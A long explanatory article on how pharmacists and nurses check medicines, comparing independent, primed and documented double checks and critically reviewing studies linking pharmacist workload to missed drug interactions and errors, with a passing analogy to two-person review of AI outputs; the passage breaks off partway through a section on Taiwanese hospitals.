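# Pharmacist workload, independent double checks, and two-person review of AI outputs

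## How medicines are checked before they reach the patient

A doctor prescribes a medicine, a pharmacist reviews the order, pharmacy staff fill it, and in a hospital a nurse gives the dose. Mistakes can happen at any of these steps, and health services rely on people at later steps to catch them. In *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, the protocol for a study in English hospitals, Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate of 237 million medication errors a year in England, over half of them made when the patient is given the dose. Most (72%) do no harm, but about 66 million could matter clinically.

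Pharmacists and nurses do much of the work of catching errors. Pharmacists do *verification*, which means reviewing a prescription, order, or filled product before the pharmacy releases it. Nurses are often required to have a second nurse check a dose before giving it. *Two-person review* of AI systems, which requires two people to approve an output before anyone acts on it, is based on the same hope that a second person will catch what the first one missed. Whether the second person does so depends on what each person looks at and what they already know when they look.

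### In a community pharmacy

For example, a doctor might prescribe the antibiotic clarithromycin to a woman who has a chest infection and uses warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Clarithromycin can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding.

At the pharmacy, a member of staff types the prescription into the computer, and many mistakes begin at this step. *Medication Incidents Related to Automated Dose Dispensing in Community Pharmacies and Hospitals* is a Dutch study of a service in which machines pack a patient's regular tablets into bags. Community pharmacies reported 227 incidents, and 43.6% of them arose while staff were entering the prescription.

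A pharmacist then reviews the prescription, checking whether the drug suits the patient's condition, whether the dose is sensible, and whether the drug will interact with anything else she takes. Software usually raises an alert when two drugs on the same record clash, but the pharmacist decides what to do about it. Someone should notice the warfarin at this stage and ring the doctor.

Next, a technician picks the box from the shelf, scans its barcode, and prints a label. A pharmacist then makes the final check by comparing the filled product with the prescription. This should catch a *dispensing error*, a difference between what the doctor prescribed and what the pharmacy supplied: the wrong drug or strength, the wrong number of tablets, or the wrong instructions on the label. The check offers little protection against the interaction, because if the doctor prescribed clarithromycin and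 the bag contains clarithromycin, the product matches the prescription.

Alivio, Teoh and Mukadam (2025), in *The road to safer dispensing*, describe much the same sequence in a hospital dispensary in Perth, Australia. The hospital introduced barcode scanning in 2017 and made a pharmacist's screening of every prescription the first step in 2021. Before 2021, technicians could start filling a prescription that no pharmacist had seen. During 2023, staff recorded 106 errors among 38,781 items at the final check. These included 27 wrong instructions, 27 wrong quantities, five wrong strengths and one wrong medicine.

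Some errors get past the final check too. Pharmacy Times' *Double Checks Are Worth the Time They Take* (2003) describes research in which community pharmacists rechecked 5,700 completed prescriptions awaiting pickup and found errors in 4.2%, or about 240. After pickup, often only the customer is left to catch an error. In the Dutch study, patients or their families discovered 54 of the community pharmacies' incidents, half of those for which the discoverer was known.

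### On a hospital ward

*Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) describes how an order is checked on a ward in a large American hospital. The doctor enters the order on a screen, where software warns of unusual doses and duplicate drugs. A pharmacist must then verify the order before the nurse can take a routine drug out of the automated dispensing cabinet, a computer-controlled store of drugs on the ward. An override exists for urgent medicines such as antidotes. At the bedside, the nurse scans barcodes to confirm the patient, medicine, dose, time and route.

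A scan compares the dose in the nurse's hand with the order. If the order is wrong, the scan confirms a wrong dose, which is why Shermock and colleagues regard the pharmacist's verification as crucial. In Finnish hospitals, pharmacists have mostly reviewed a limited range of orders, on weekdays and after the fact, so a nurse can give the medicine before any pharmacist has looked at the order. Helsinki University Hospital has begun to review orders earlier. Its nurses scan the outer package because single-dose packs are not yet available, so the scan identifies the drug but not how much of it the nurse has drawn up.

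| Check | What the checker looks at | Errors it should catch | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's review of the order | The order, the patient's record and the pharmacist's own knowledge | Harmful interaction; unsuitable drug or dose | Mistakes that staff make later in filling or giving it |
| Final check of the filled product | Product and label against the prescription | Wrong drug, strength, quantity or instructions | A faulty prescription, correctly filled |
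| Nurse's check at the bedside | Patient, drug and dose against the order | Wrong patient, drug, dose, time or route | A faulty order, correctly followed |

Hospitals have a second nurse check some high-alert medicines, those that do serious harm when something goes wrong, at the bedside. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the American Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), recommends this only for a very select set of drugs, tasks and patients. ISMP considers barcode scanning the more reliable way to confirm the drug, the dose and the patient. A second person may be the best protection against a wrongly programmed infusion pump or a mix-up between lines, which scanning the drug would not reveal.

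### One dose, checked three ways

Suppose a doctor orders an injection at 15 mg per kilogram for a child who weighs 16 kg. The right dose is 240 mg. The vial holds 100 mg per millilitre, so the nurse should draw up 2.4 mL. Instead, she makes a multiplication error, gets 340 mg, and draws up 3.4 mL.

In a *single check*, only one person checks the medicine. A nurse, for example, checks her own calculation and syringe. She may spot a mistake, but ISMP notes that people find other people's errors more easily than their own because they tend to see what they expect to see. Single checks are common where there are few staff. ISMP Canada has pointed out that hospitals with one pharmacist on duty at night or at weekends may dispense medicines without a second check.

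In an *independent double check*, two people each check from the original source, and the second does not know what the first found. For example, the second nurse takes the chart and the vial, works out the dose, and writes down 240 mg and 2.4 mL before looking at her colleague's figures. The answers disagree, so the nurses go back to find out why.

A *primed double check* also involves two people, but the first shares information that may influence the second. For example, the first nurse tells her colleague that the syringe contains 340 mg in 3.4 mL. ISMP gives a similar example: "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The second nurse reads the vial and the syringe and finds that 3.4 mL of this solution does contain 340 mg. The mistake is in the earlier multiplication, which she has no particular reason to check. If the two nurses do the calculation together, that is also a primed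 check, because either can lead the other into the same mistake.

Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, argue that people use the word "checking" for three different mental tasks. Working out a dose generates new information. Comparing a label with a prescription matches two existing pieces of information, and this is the only task they define as a check. Noticing that 340 mg seems a lot for a small child is a plausibility review, which draws on the nurse's own knowledge. Independence suits calculation well, but it can never be complete for a comparison, because a person has to read one item first and so comes to the other with an expectation. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest ways to weaken that expectation, such as reading the digits of a pump rate from right to left. They would also like researchers to stop using the term "primed check"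 and describe each procedure instead. The term is still used, partly because it describes something that happens constantly on wards.

Nurses disagree about what a double check is. In a survey of paediatric nurses cited in a Macquarie University publication, 40% said that both nurses do the task independently and then compare answers, while 34% said that one nurse does the task and the other checks it.

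### The second signature

A *documented check* is a second signature on the record, whatever the signer examined. The chart looks the same whether the second nurse did the calculation, listened to the first nurse's answer, or signed without looking.

Staff may not agree on what the second signature certifies. In *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, which covers 16 English hospital trusts, pharmacists and nurses at one trust found that their policy could be read two ways. The second signature was meant to confirm that the right patient was receiving the right drug at the correct pump settings, but the nurses in the discussion had thought it covered only the contents of the bag or syringe. Researchers who observed children's wards for *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* saw nurses satisfy a two-signature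 rule with primed checks, which the researchers called "performative at best".

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* that studies frequently count a documented second check as adherence to the rule, whether or not it was independent. A hospital can therefore report excellent compliance while hardly any of its checks are independent. Observers in one children's hospital found that only about one in a hundred mandated double checks was independent. Hospitals also require a second person to prevent theft of controlled drugs such as opioids, and a witness who only watches is useful for that purpose.

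### Why a second check should help

The case for a second checker rests on multiplication. Suppose each of two nurses misses one error in ten. Out of 100 wrong doses, the first nurse catches 90 and lets 10 through. If the second nurse misses one in ten of those, a single wrong dose out of the original 100 reaches a patient. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

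The figure of 1 in 100 comes from multiplying 0.1 by 0.1. The first 0.1 is the first nurse's miss rate. The second rests on the assumption that errors the first nurse missed are no harder for the second nurse to find than other errors.

ISMP makes the argument with different numbers. In its example, 10% of items contain an error and a second check detects 95% of them, leaving 0.5%. The 95% is the highest rate in the studies ISMP lists, and it comes from a 1998 study of dispensing errors and a 2001 study in which researchers put artificial errors into medication carts and sample pharmacy orders. An anaesthesia study on the same list gives 58%, which would reduce the 10% only to 4.2%.

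The assumption can fail even when the two checkers never speak to each other. ISMP separates errors that arise in one person's thinking, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as a badly designed label. A second nurse will rarely make the same slip in arithmetic but will face the same confusing label. If the 16 kg child's weight had been recorded as 26 kg, two nurses working from the chart in separate rooms would both arrive at 390 mg, and their matching answers would seem to confirm the dose. Only a nurse who looked at the child and doubted the recorded weight would stop it.

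*Dependence* is the degree to which the second checker is more likely to miss an error because the first missed it. Shared surroundings and priming both contribute to it. If the second checker misses everything the first missed, 10 wrong doses in 100 still reach patients, and the second check has taken time without catching any errors.

### How researchers count errors

To find out which of these situations holds in practice, somebody has to count errors, and the count depends heavily on the method.

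Most hospitals already collect voluntary reports, in which staff write down the mistakes they notice. These reports cost little and cover every shift, but they miss most of what goes wrong. The National Academies' *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) attributes the low numbers to time pressure, fear of punishment and the feeling that nothing will come of a report. *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (2024) concluded that failure to detect errors is probably also a significant reason why so few are reported. The review *Medication-related adverse events in health care* states that other methods have detected up to eight times as many events.

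Staff at the Perth dispensary recorded no errors among 3,383 items in March and 26 among 3,414 in October. Alivio and colleagues note that the two months with the highest error rates, August and October, were busy, but May was the busiest month of the year and had one recorded error. Differences that large probably depend a good deal on who was filling in the form, and Alivio and colleagues acknowledge that staff under-reported. Comparisons of reported errors on busy and quiet days all have this problem, because on busy days staff have less time to notice and record errors as well as less time to check.

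Direct observation can find errors that staff do not notice. In *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, an observer follows the nurse, notes each dose as she gives it, and later compares the notes with the prescription. *Systematic review of medication safety assessment methods* covered 28 studies that compared methods with each other. Observation identified the most problems and incident reports the fewest. The recheck of 5,700 finished prescriptions also relied on someone looking for errors. Its error rate of 4.2% is about fifteen times the 0.27% that staff recorded in Perth, but the two figures come from different countries, decades and kinds of pharmacy, so the difference in method cannot explain the whole gap.

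Observation is expensive, and nurses may take more care while someone watches them. The observer treats the prescription as the standard, so a harmful order counts as correct if the nurse follows it. Observation gives the number of errors that reached patients, but calculating a checker's miss rate requires the number of errors the checker faced, including those corrected before anyone recorded them.

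To measure how often checkers miss errors, researchers plant a known number of mistakes and count how many the checker finds. This gives the miss rate used in the multiplication argument. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with eight hazards, participants identified or avoided a median of six. Only 55% identified the incorrect drug, and 60% noticed that the name on the wristband did not match the electronic record. Planted errors cannot show how often real mistakes occur, and people in a simulation generally know that there is something to find. The pharmacists in Perth, by contrast, recorded only about one error per 366 items.

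## Prescriptions per hour and missed drug interactions in 672 American pharmacies

Busy staff may record fewer of their mistakes, so researchers studying whether high prescription volume weakens checking need a record that does not depend on staff noticing mistakes. Insurance claims are one such record, because an American pharmacy sends the insurer a claim for each prescription it wants paid, and the claim shows which drug went to which patient.

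Malone, Abarca and colleagues (2007), in *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics*, used claims in this way to find out whether pharmacies with a heavier workload supplied more combinations of drugs that can interact harmfully. They measured workload in *prescriptions per pharmacist hour*, the number of prescriptions a pharmacy processes divided by the hours its pharmacists work.

### Joining a survey to insurance claims

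The researchers surveyed community pharmacies in 18 metropolitan areas about their prescription volume, staffing, software and equipment. They then obtained the claims that these pharmacies had sent between January and March 2003 to four pharmacy benefit managers, which process drug claims for insurers. They used a list of 25 drug interactions to work out how often each pharmacy had dispensed a combination that might harm the patient.

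The analysis covered 672 pharmacies, 81% of which belonged to chains. On average, they filled 1,375 prescriptions a week and had 1.2 pharmacists on duty while open. The mean workload was 14.1 prescriptions per pharmacist hour, or about one every 4 minutes. In that time the pharmacist might have to review the prescription, check the filled product, answer the telephone and talk to a customer.

These missed interactions point to a problem in the pharmacist's review of the order. They are not dispensing errors, because the product matches the prescription, as it did with the clarithromycin and warfarin.

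Malone and colleagues analysed the counts with a Poisson model, a standard method for events that are fairly rare. In outline, it has this form:

log(interactions per claim) = a + b × (prescriptions per pharmacist hour) + terms for staffing, software and other features.

With the extra terms, the model compares pharmacies that differ in workload but have similar staffing and software. Because the left side is a logarithm, each additional prescription per hour multiplies the expected rate of interactions by a constant factor, e^b, estimated at 1.03. The paper reports this factor as an odds ratio, which is almost the same as a ratio of rates when events are rare. A pharmacist who handles 15.1 prescriptions an hour instead of 14.1 has about 17 seconds less for each one, and the model predicts 3% more interactions.

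Each additional prescription per hour multiplies the predicted rate of interactions by 1.03, so ten more raise it by about 34% (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34).

| Prescriptions per pharmacist hour | Minutes for each | Predicted increase in interactions | Increase using the ends of the abstract's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.1 (the mean) | 4.3 | – | – |
| 15.1 | 4.0 | 3% | 2.8% to 4.8% |
| 19.1 | 3.1 | 16% | 15% to 26% |
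| 24.1 | 2.5 | 34% | 32% to 60% |

These are relative increases. If an average pharmacy dispensed 10 of the listed interactions in every 10,000 claims (an invented figure), a pharmacy filling 24.1 prescriptions an hour would dispense 13 or 14. That pharmacy would be working 70% faster than average, and its predicted rate depends heavily on the assumption that every extra prescription an hour adds the same 3%.

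### Where the abstract and the results table disagree

The last column of the table is wide because of a probable mistake in the abstract, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.028 to 1.048. This kind of model should produce an interval almost centered on its estimate, but the midpoint here is 1.038, too far from the estimate of 1.03 for rounding to explain. The paper's results table gives a different interval, so 1.048 is not a sound basis for arguing that the effect might be as large as 60%.

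The abstract and the results table also differ on the direction of two effects. In the abstract, Malone and colleagues list internet receipt of orders, and software with detailed pharmacological information about interactions, among the factors that increase risk, but in the table both are associated with a lower risk. The table is the better guide because it gives the estimates. The abstract may have grouped together factors that were significant in either direction.

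The staffing estimate is harder to interpret because the abstract gives a ratio of 1.10 (interval 1.09 to 1.11) for "pharmacy staffing", but its conclusion refers to higher "pharmacy workload". If the result means that pharmacies with more staff dispensed more interacting drugs, understaffing cannot fully explain the study's findings.

The narrow interval of 1.09 to 1.11 is also somewhat suspect. A Poisson model assumes that counts vary only as much as chance would produce. Pharmacies differ more than that, since one may be next to a heart clinic and another next to a university. Unless the researchers allowed for this extra variation, their intervals are too narrow.

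### Does a heavier workload cause the interactions?

Only about a quarter of the pharmacies that received the survey answered it. This could create a false link between workload and missed interactions if, for example, badly run busy pharmacies were more willing to reply than well-run busy ones. There is no obvious reason to expect that, but nobody can rule it out from the replies.

A bigger problem is that busy pharmacies may have sicker patients. A patient who takes 4 drugs has 6 possible pairs that could interact, and a patient who takes 8 has 28, so twice as many prescriptions bring nearly five times as many possible interactions. A pharmacy with many patients like the second will be busier and will dispense more interacting pairs per prescription, even if its pharmacists check as well as everyone else's. Adjusting for staffing and software, which the survey covered, would not correct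 for this.

Some of the interactions in the claims were probably also deliberate. In the warfarin example, the pharmacist might call the doctor, learn that the doctor knows about the risk and has arranged extra blood tests, and then dispense the clarithromycin. The claim would look the same as if no one had noticed the interaction. Doctors and pharmacists who look after very ill patients will make more decisions like this, which again could make busy pharmacies look worse than they are.

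Malone and colleagues did not examine whether any patients were harmed. A 34% increase in potential interactions could mean a much smaller increase in injuries if most of the additional interactions are ones a pharmacist would reasonably let through.

However, the workload figure for each pharmacy is a survey average, which hides the difference between a quiet Tuesday morning and a Friday evening. Such rough measurement usually makes a real effect look smaller. If pharmacists miss interactions mainly during rushes, the effect of those rushes could be considerably larger than 3% per prescription.

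The study is therefore reasonable evidence that pharmacies with heavier workloads are more likely to miss drug interactions, though the association is not large. It is weak evidence of how many interactions a pharmacy would prevent by hiring another pharmacist.

### Busy and quiet hours in one pharmacy

Comparing a pharmacy's busy hours with its own quiet hours avoids some of these problems, because the patients and software stay much the same. In 1983, Guernsey and colleagues studied hourly volume in an American hospital's outpatient pharmacy. *Incidence, type and causes of dispensing errors* (James, Barlow and colleagues, 2009), a review of 60 papers, describes the results. Observers found 1,165 errors in 9,394 prescriptions, or 12.4 per 100. Potentially serious errors rose in a straight line with the number of prescriptions dispensed. The r² was 0.78, which, taken at face value, means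 that volume accounted for 78% of the variation in these errors.

This is the strongest relationship in the literature on hourly volume, but it may not show that checking got worse. If staff make 12 errors per 100 prescriptions however fast they work, an hour with 50 prescriptions will have 6 errors and an hour with 100 will have 12. Errors would then rise in a straight line with volume even though nobody had become less careful. The finding is evidence of weaker checking only if the researchers compared errors per prescription, and the review's description doesn't make clear whether they did.

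The r² of 0.78 may also be too high. James and colleagues print another r² in the same review as −0.422, but a squared number can't be negative, so some of the figures they label r² must be ordinary correlations. If 0.78 is one of these, volume accounted for about 61% of the variation.

Kistner and colleagues later did a similar study in another American hospital outpatient pharmacy and found no correlation between prescriptions per hour and the total number of errors. Of 9,846 prescriptions, 1,229 (12.5%) contained at least one error, so neither an unusually careful pharmacy nor a shortage of errors to analyse explains the lack of correlation.

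The two results can both be right. Guernsey and colleagues found their relationship for potentially serious errors, whereas Kistner and colleagues counted all errors. Many errors in outpatient pharmacies are minor label mistakes, such as the wrong number of refills. If hurry mainly affects serious errors, a total of mostly minor ones could hide the effect. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

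In their discussion, James and colleagues cite two studies, including Kistner's, as showing that high workload increases errors. However, they report in their results section that Kistner's study found no relationship, so only one of the two supports the claim and the other counts against it.

Both studies also measured workload as prescriptions dispensed per hour, without accounting for how many people were working. An hour with 100 prescriptions and five pharmacists is easier than an hour with 60 prescriptions and two pharmacists. Malone and colleagues improved on this by dividing by pharmacist hours, but their measure leaves out technicians.

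### Checking at speed in a simulated pharmacy

In a laboratory, researchers can set the pace of work, so sicker patients and staffing differences don't affect the results. Anthony Grasha, a psychologist at the University of Cincinnati, ran several such experiments with colleagues.

Grasha and Schell (2001), in *Psychosocial Factors, Workload, and Human Error in a Simulated Pharmacy Dispensing Task*, had participants fill 42 simulated orders in either 70 or 80 minutes. The difference was small, at about 1 minute 40 seconds per order versus 1 minute 54 seconds. The faster pace predicted more mistakes in choosing the product, but the slower pace predicted more data-entry errors. Stress in participants' relationships and low college grades also predicted some kinds of error. With so many possible predictors, a few will look important by chance, and the slower-pace result may be one of them.

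In *Workload, Error Detection, and Experienced Stress in a Simulated Pharmacy Verification Task*, Reilley, Grasha and Schafer (2002) tested verification more directly and with a larger difference in speed. They trained 102 college-aged people to check simulated prescriptions for errors. Over 120 minutes, one group had 72 orders to check (100 seconds each) and the other had 120 (60 seconds each). The faster group was slightly worse at detecting errors and had particular difficulty with data-entry mistakes. The number of errors found varied a lot among its members.

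A 67% increase in workload produced only a modest decline in detection and had no significant effect on participants' mood or on how hard they said the work was. If pharmacists are similar, they may not feel a difference when the pace goes up, and so may have no reason to slow down.

These speeds are much higher than 14.1 an hour, but the participants were not pharmacists and did not have to ring doctors, deal with customers or look for interactions in a patient's record. The experiment can show how speed affects attention to detail when trained students compare labels in a quiet room for two hours, but it has less bearing on whether a pharmacist with twenty years' experience remembers that an antibiotic is dangerous with warfarin.

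### No sign of a safe speed

None of these studies found a threshold speed above which checking becomes less reliable, and most could not have. Malone and colleagues used a model in which each extra prescription has the same proportional effect at every speed, and Guernsey and colleagues fitted a straight line. The laboratory experiments each compared only two speeds, too few to show where reliability starts to fall. This matters for any legal limit on volume, which must be set at a specific number.

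A study of lighting used a design that would also suit research on work speed. James and colleagues report that Buchanan and colleagues set the lights in a busy army pharmacy to three levels. The error rate was 3.8% at 45 foot-candles, 3.9% at 102 and 2.6% at 146, so a comparison of only the two lower levels would have missed the substantial drop at the highest. Staff and workload may have differed between levels, so these figures may not be reliable. Nobody in the studies above set three or more work speeds and compared the error rates.

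### What happens when there is too little time

The simplest explanation for a link between volume and missed interactions is that busier pharmacists spend less time on each prescription and sometimes skip the review altogether. *Causes of medication errors in community pharmacies* (El Hajj, Robinson-Barella and colleagues, 2026) brings together 13 qualitative studies, most of them from the United States and England, and includes direct testimony of this. A dispenser at a large chain said that when staff fell behind, they filled the prescriptions, checked the products and delivered them. At the end of the day, the pharmacist did the clinical checks on a batch of those prescriptions.

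A review done this way may still find the interaction between clarithromycin and warfarin, but by then the patient may have taken the first tablets. An insurer's claims would show that the pharmacy dispensed interacting drugs, while the pharmacy's records might show a completed clinical check.

Pharmacists may also dismiss alerts without reading them. Software can raise alerts for many drug combinations, including some that rarely cause trouble. A pharmacist with a queue who has found most of the day's alerts unimportant has good reason to close the next one quickly. Malone and colleagues could not tell from their claims data whether this happened, because the data do not include what appeared on the screen or how long anyone looked at it.

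The table links detailed information about an interaction to lower risk, while the abstract links it to higher risk. If the table is right, explaining an alert may help the pharmacist decide whether to act on it. If the abstract were right, more information might just mean more text to skip. The abstract also links higher risk to software that lets a pharmacy change how sensitive its alerts are. A pharmacy could use this feature to turn off useful warnings, but the link might also exist because pharmacies with many complicated patients want the feature most.

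### Interruptions

Busy pharmacies also have more customers at the counter and more phone calls. Researchers at Monash University reviewed 51 studies of interruptions and distractions during dispensing. The main sources were customers' questions in person, phone calls, and staff questions about matters outside the pharmacist's job, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Pharmacist distraction during dispensing* (2025). Rates varied, but pharmacists could face up to 20 interruptions an hour, which would be more than one per prescription at 14.1 prescriptions an hour.

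El Hajj and colleagues quote observers' notes about a locum, a pharmacist on temporary cover, who was alone in an English pharmacy from 10:58. He left a half-finished prescription to serve a customer while the phone rang. He went back to it at 11:00, and another customer came in. At 11:04 the prescription was still waiting. By 11:09 the phone had rung twice more and about five people were in the queue, and he told the observer that he could not split himself into two.

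In an interview about a mistake, another pharmacist remembered working while patients reached over to pick things up. The pharmacist held up a box of metformin, a diabetes drug, and asked the patient whether they had had it before. The patient said yes, but the tablets were 500 mg and should have been 850 mg. The pharmacist's question was about the name of the drug, so the patient had no particular reason to look at the strength.

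Accounts like these show that interruptions and skipped checks happen, but not how often they lead to errors. People who have made a mistake may also prefer to blame their workload. The best quantitative evidence on interruptions comes from Flynn, Barker and colleagues (1999), who videotaped 14 pharmacists and 10 technicians in a hospital's outpatient pharmacy over 23 days. An investigator compared each of 5,072 filled prescriptions with the doctor's order and found 164 errors (3.23%), 80% of them on the label. The researchers then counted 2,022 interruptions on the tapes.

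Prescriptions often came in sets for one patient. Staff made errors in 6.65% of the sets in which they were interrupted and 5.67% of the rest. The difference, about 11 errors across 1,143 interrupted sets, was not statistically significant. Half-hours with more interruptions did have significantly more errors. Interruptions may therefore add to the general load on everyone in the room without causing many more errors in the prescription a person was working on.

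The researchers suggested this was because someone who returns to a prescription after an interruption has to work out where they were, and may notice an error while doing so. One pharmacist quoted by El Hajj and colleagues closed any electronic prescription that a customer interrupted halfway through and started again from the beginning. The explanation is also consistent with a 2002 Pharmacy Times overview of Grasha's research, which reported a 21% reduction in errors when pharmacists periodically monitored their own work.

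James and colleagues report that, unexpectedly, more noise went with fewer errors in the same videotaped pharmacy. Flynn and colleagues also tested how easily irrelevant detail distracted the staff, and the more distractible pharmacists had higher error rates. Such individual differences make it harder to predict the effect of a given number of interruptions.

In *The association of subjective workload dimensions on quality of care*, community pharmacists rated their own workload and performance. Those with a high volume of work tended to be less satisfied with their jobs, but those whose work required more thought tended to be more satisfied. More satisfied pharmacists also tended to rate their performance higher. *The relationships among work stress, strain and self-reported errors in UK community pharmacy* was an internet survey of British pharmacists, in which those who felt they had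 a higher workload also reported more dispensing errors. Both studies depend on pharmacists' own accounts, and a pharmacist who is having a bad month may answer every question more negatively.

Hurry and interruptions also make successive checks less independent, because a rush at the counter affects the technician who picks the box and the pharmacist who checks it at the same time. If both are more likely to miss things during the same hour, more of the technician's errors will reach the pharmacist when the pharmacist is less likely to catch them.

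Few researchers have tested ways to reduce interruptions. Studies in the Monash review tried limiting customers' direct access to the pharmacist during dispensing, or changing the order of work or the layout of the room. El Hajj and colleagues include a field note from an English pharmacy that had started a 7 a.m. session to keep up with its workload. The pharmacist had noticed fewer errors in that session and wondered whether it was because the phone was not ringing. Nobody had yet analysed the error reports in detail.

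## Workload and reported errors in hospital pharmacies in Houston and Taiwan

Researchers have also used hospitals' own error reports to study workload. A study in Houston found more reported errors on busy shifts, while a study in Taiwan found fewer in busy months, at least in its first four years. Both results are hard to interpret because a heavy workload can affect reporting as well as checking.

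### Errors per shift in Houston

Gorbach (2013), in *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, studied 50 pharmacists who verified 1,887,751 orders at a large Houston hospital from July 2011 to June 2012. She and her colleagues published the work in a journal in 2015. The hospital's voluntary reporting system contained 92 of the pharmacists' verification errors, or 4.87 per 100,000 orders. According to Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs*, 31 of the 50 pharmacists made at least one of these errors.

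Gorbach measured workload as the average number of orders that each pharmacist on a shift verified. In *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely?*, Ross (2015) reports that Gorbach found 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when pharmacists verified 100 to 200 orders each, 8.44 when they verified 201 to 400, and 11.11 when they verified more than 400.

The number of errors per 100 shifts is 4.3 times as high for the busiest shifts as for the quietest. How much of that difference comes from weaker checking depends on what a shift is. If a shift were one pharmacist's working day, 1.9 million orders at about 300 a day would fill roughly 6,300 shifts, and 92 errors would come to 1.5 per 100 shifts. This is impossible because the overall rate can't be lower than all three published rates. If a shift is a period worked by the whole department, three a day for 366 days make 1,098 shifts, and 92 errors come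 to 8.4 per 100, which is consistent with the published rates.

At least two sets of whole numbers reproduce all three published rates and add up to 92 errors in 1,098 shifts. One is 4 errors in 155 shifts, 53 in 628 and 35 in 315. Another is 6 in 233, 32 in 379 and 54 in 486. These are reconstructions, not published counts, but in both the rate for the quietest shifts comes from only 4 or 6 reports.

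As with Guernsey and colleagues' hourly counts, a department's errors per shift can rise with volume even if the risk per order stays the same:

expected errors per shift = pharmacists on duty × orders per pharmacist × risk per order.

The table divides each rate by a typical workload to estimate how much of the rise is left. These workloads are guesses, since Ross gives only ranges.

| Orders per pharmacist | Reported errors per 100 shifts | Typical workload (assumed) | Errors per 100 shifts, for every 100 orders per pharmacist |
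|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 2.58 | 150 | 1.7 |
| 201–400 | 8.44 | 300 | 2.8 |
| Over 400 | 11.11 | 450 | 2.5 |

On these assumptions, the risk per order is about 64% higher at 201–400 orders than at 100–200, and it drops slightly when there are more than 400. The busiest shifts have four times as many errors as the quietest, but their risk per order is about 44% higher.

The 44% may still be too high, because the calculation assumes that the same number of pharmacists worked every shift. The night shift had the lowest error rate, and weekends had a lower rate than weekdays. Many of the quietest shifts were probably nights and weekends, when fewer pharmacists were there to make errors. A constant risk of 4.87 errors per 100,000 orders would produce the three published rates if an average of 3.5 pharmacists worked the quietest shifts, 5.8 the middle ones and 5.1 the busiest. Those are believable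 staffing levels for a hospital of this size.

Chance could also explain the difference. If pharmacists on the 155 quiet shifts had missed errors at the same rate per order as those on the 201–400 shifts, with the same staffing, they would have had six or seven reports instead of four. A shortfall that large would happen by chance about one time in five.

Drug Topics quotes Gorbach and colleagues as finding the highest risk of errors when pharmacists verified more than 400 orders. This is true of the risk per shift, but the risk per order matters more to a patient, and the figures do not show that it keeps rising. The Houston results are weak evidence that busy pharmacists check less well, and they provide no evidence that 400 orders is a danger point. Gorbach and colleagues wanted more research before anyone set a safe maximum number of orders per hour.

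### Ninety-two reports from 1.9 million orders

Kevin Garey, who worked on the study, told Pharmacy Times that his main conclusion was "how remarkably safe" order verification was overall. That conclusion depends on the error reports being fairly complete, which they almost certainly weren't.

*Pharmacist intervention on prescribing errors* (2021) cites research in which 8.8 to 14.7 of every 100 hospital orders contained a prescribing error. Even at the lower rate, Houston's doctors would have made about 166,000 errors that year. If the pharmacists had missed only 92 of them, they would have caught 99.94%. The highest detection rate on ISMP's list of studies was 95%, at which they would have missed about 8,300 errors. Many of the prescribing errors would have been trivial, and ordering software may have stopped some before a pharmacist saw them, but there would have to be a great many such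 cases to reduce 8,300 to 92.

The reports also seem to overrepresent errors that are easy to discover afterwards. Ross gives separate rates for near misses (1.01), errors that reached the patient without serious harm (3.76) and errors that caused harm (0.11). These add up to the overall rate per 100,000 orders, so they must represent about 19, 71 and 2 errors. Nurses and others probably caught far more than 19 of the errors that pharmacists missed that year before the patient got the medicine, with nurses correcting many of them without filing a report.

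The most common single problem was a duplicate order for pneumococcal vaccine, which made up 13% of the reports. A second vaccination is easy to spot in a patient's record, while a dose that is somewhat too high for a patient with weak kidneys may go unnoticed.

Under-reporting may also distort the comparison between shifts. Busy staff may skip reports, which would hide part of a real rise in errors. But a busy shift may also have more people to notice a mistake, which would exaggerate the rise. The Houston figures cannot separate these effects, but the Taiwanese study provides more information about them.

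### Fewer suggestions to doctors in Taiwan

Pharmacists in Taiwan do all the dispensing because the country does not allow technicians to help. *Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services* (Shao, Chan and colleagues, 2020) studied two large hospitals, one in the north and one in the south, from 2012 to 2018. In an average month, 394 pharmacists dispensed 463,587 prescriptions, or 52 per pharmacist per working day.

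Shao and colleagues counted two kinds of report. A prescription suggestion records that a pharmacist raised a problem with the doctor, such as too high a dose. Pharmacists reported 30 of these and 8 dispensing errors (wrong drugs or wrong amounts) per 10,000 prescriptions.

The researchers fitted a Poisson model to the monthly figures, as Malone and colleagues did with their claims. Each additional prescription per pharmacist per day was associated with about 2% fewer suggestions (rate ratio 0.979) and about 4% fewer reported dispensing errors (0.957). The model allows the effect of workload to change over time, so these two estimates probably describe the start of the study better than the whole. Separate estimates for 2012–2015 and 2016–2018 are easier to interpret. For suggestions, the two periods had similar decreases of 3.3% and 2.2% per additional prescription.

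As the hospitals hired more pharmacists, the daily workload fell from 53 prescriptions to 47. A 2% effect per prescription compounds to about 14% over six prescriptions, close to the 12% by which suggestions rose. However, the hospitals were also improving their prescribing software during these years, including its checks for drug interactions and allergies, and Taiwanese pharmacists were getting more clinical training. Either change could have produced more suggestions without any change in workload.

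Shao and colleagues think that pharmacists who have less to dispense have more time for review. If so, workload should most affect the suggestions that take longest to make. They sorted the suggestions that doctors accepted into three kinds. Corrections of slips that doctors made while entering a prescription were the quickest. Suggestions prompted by a software alert took longer. Suggestions that no alert prompted, such as changing an antibiotic dose to suit a patient's kidney function, took the longest.

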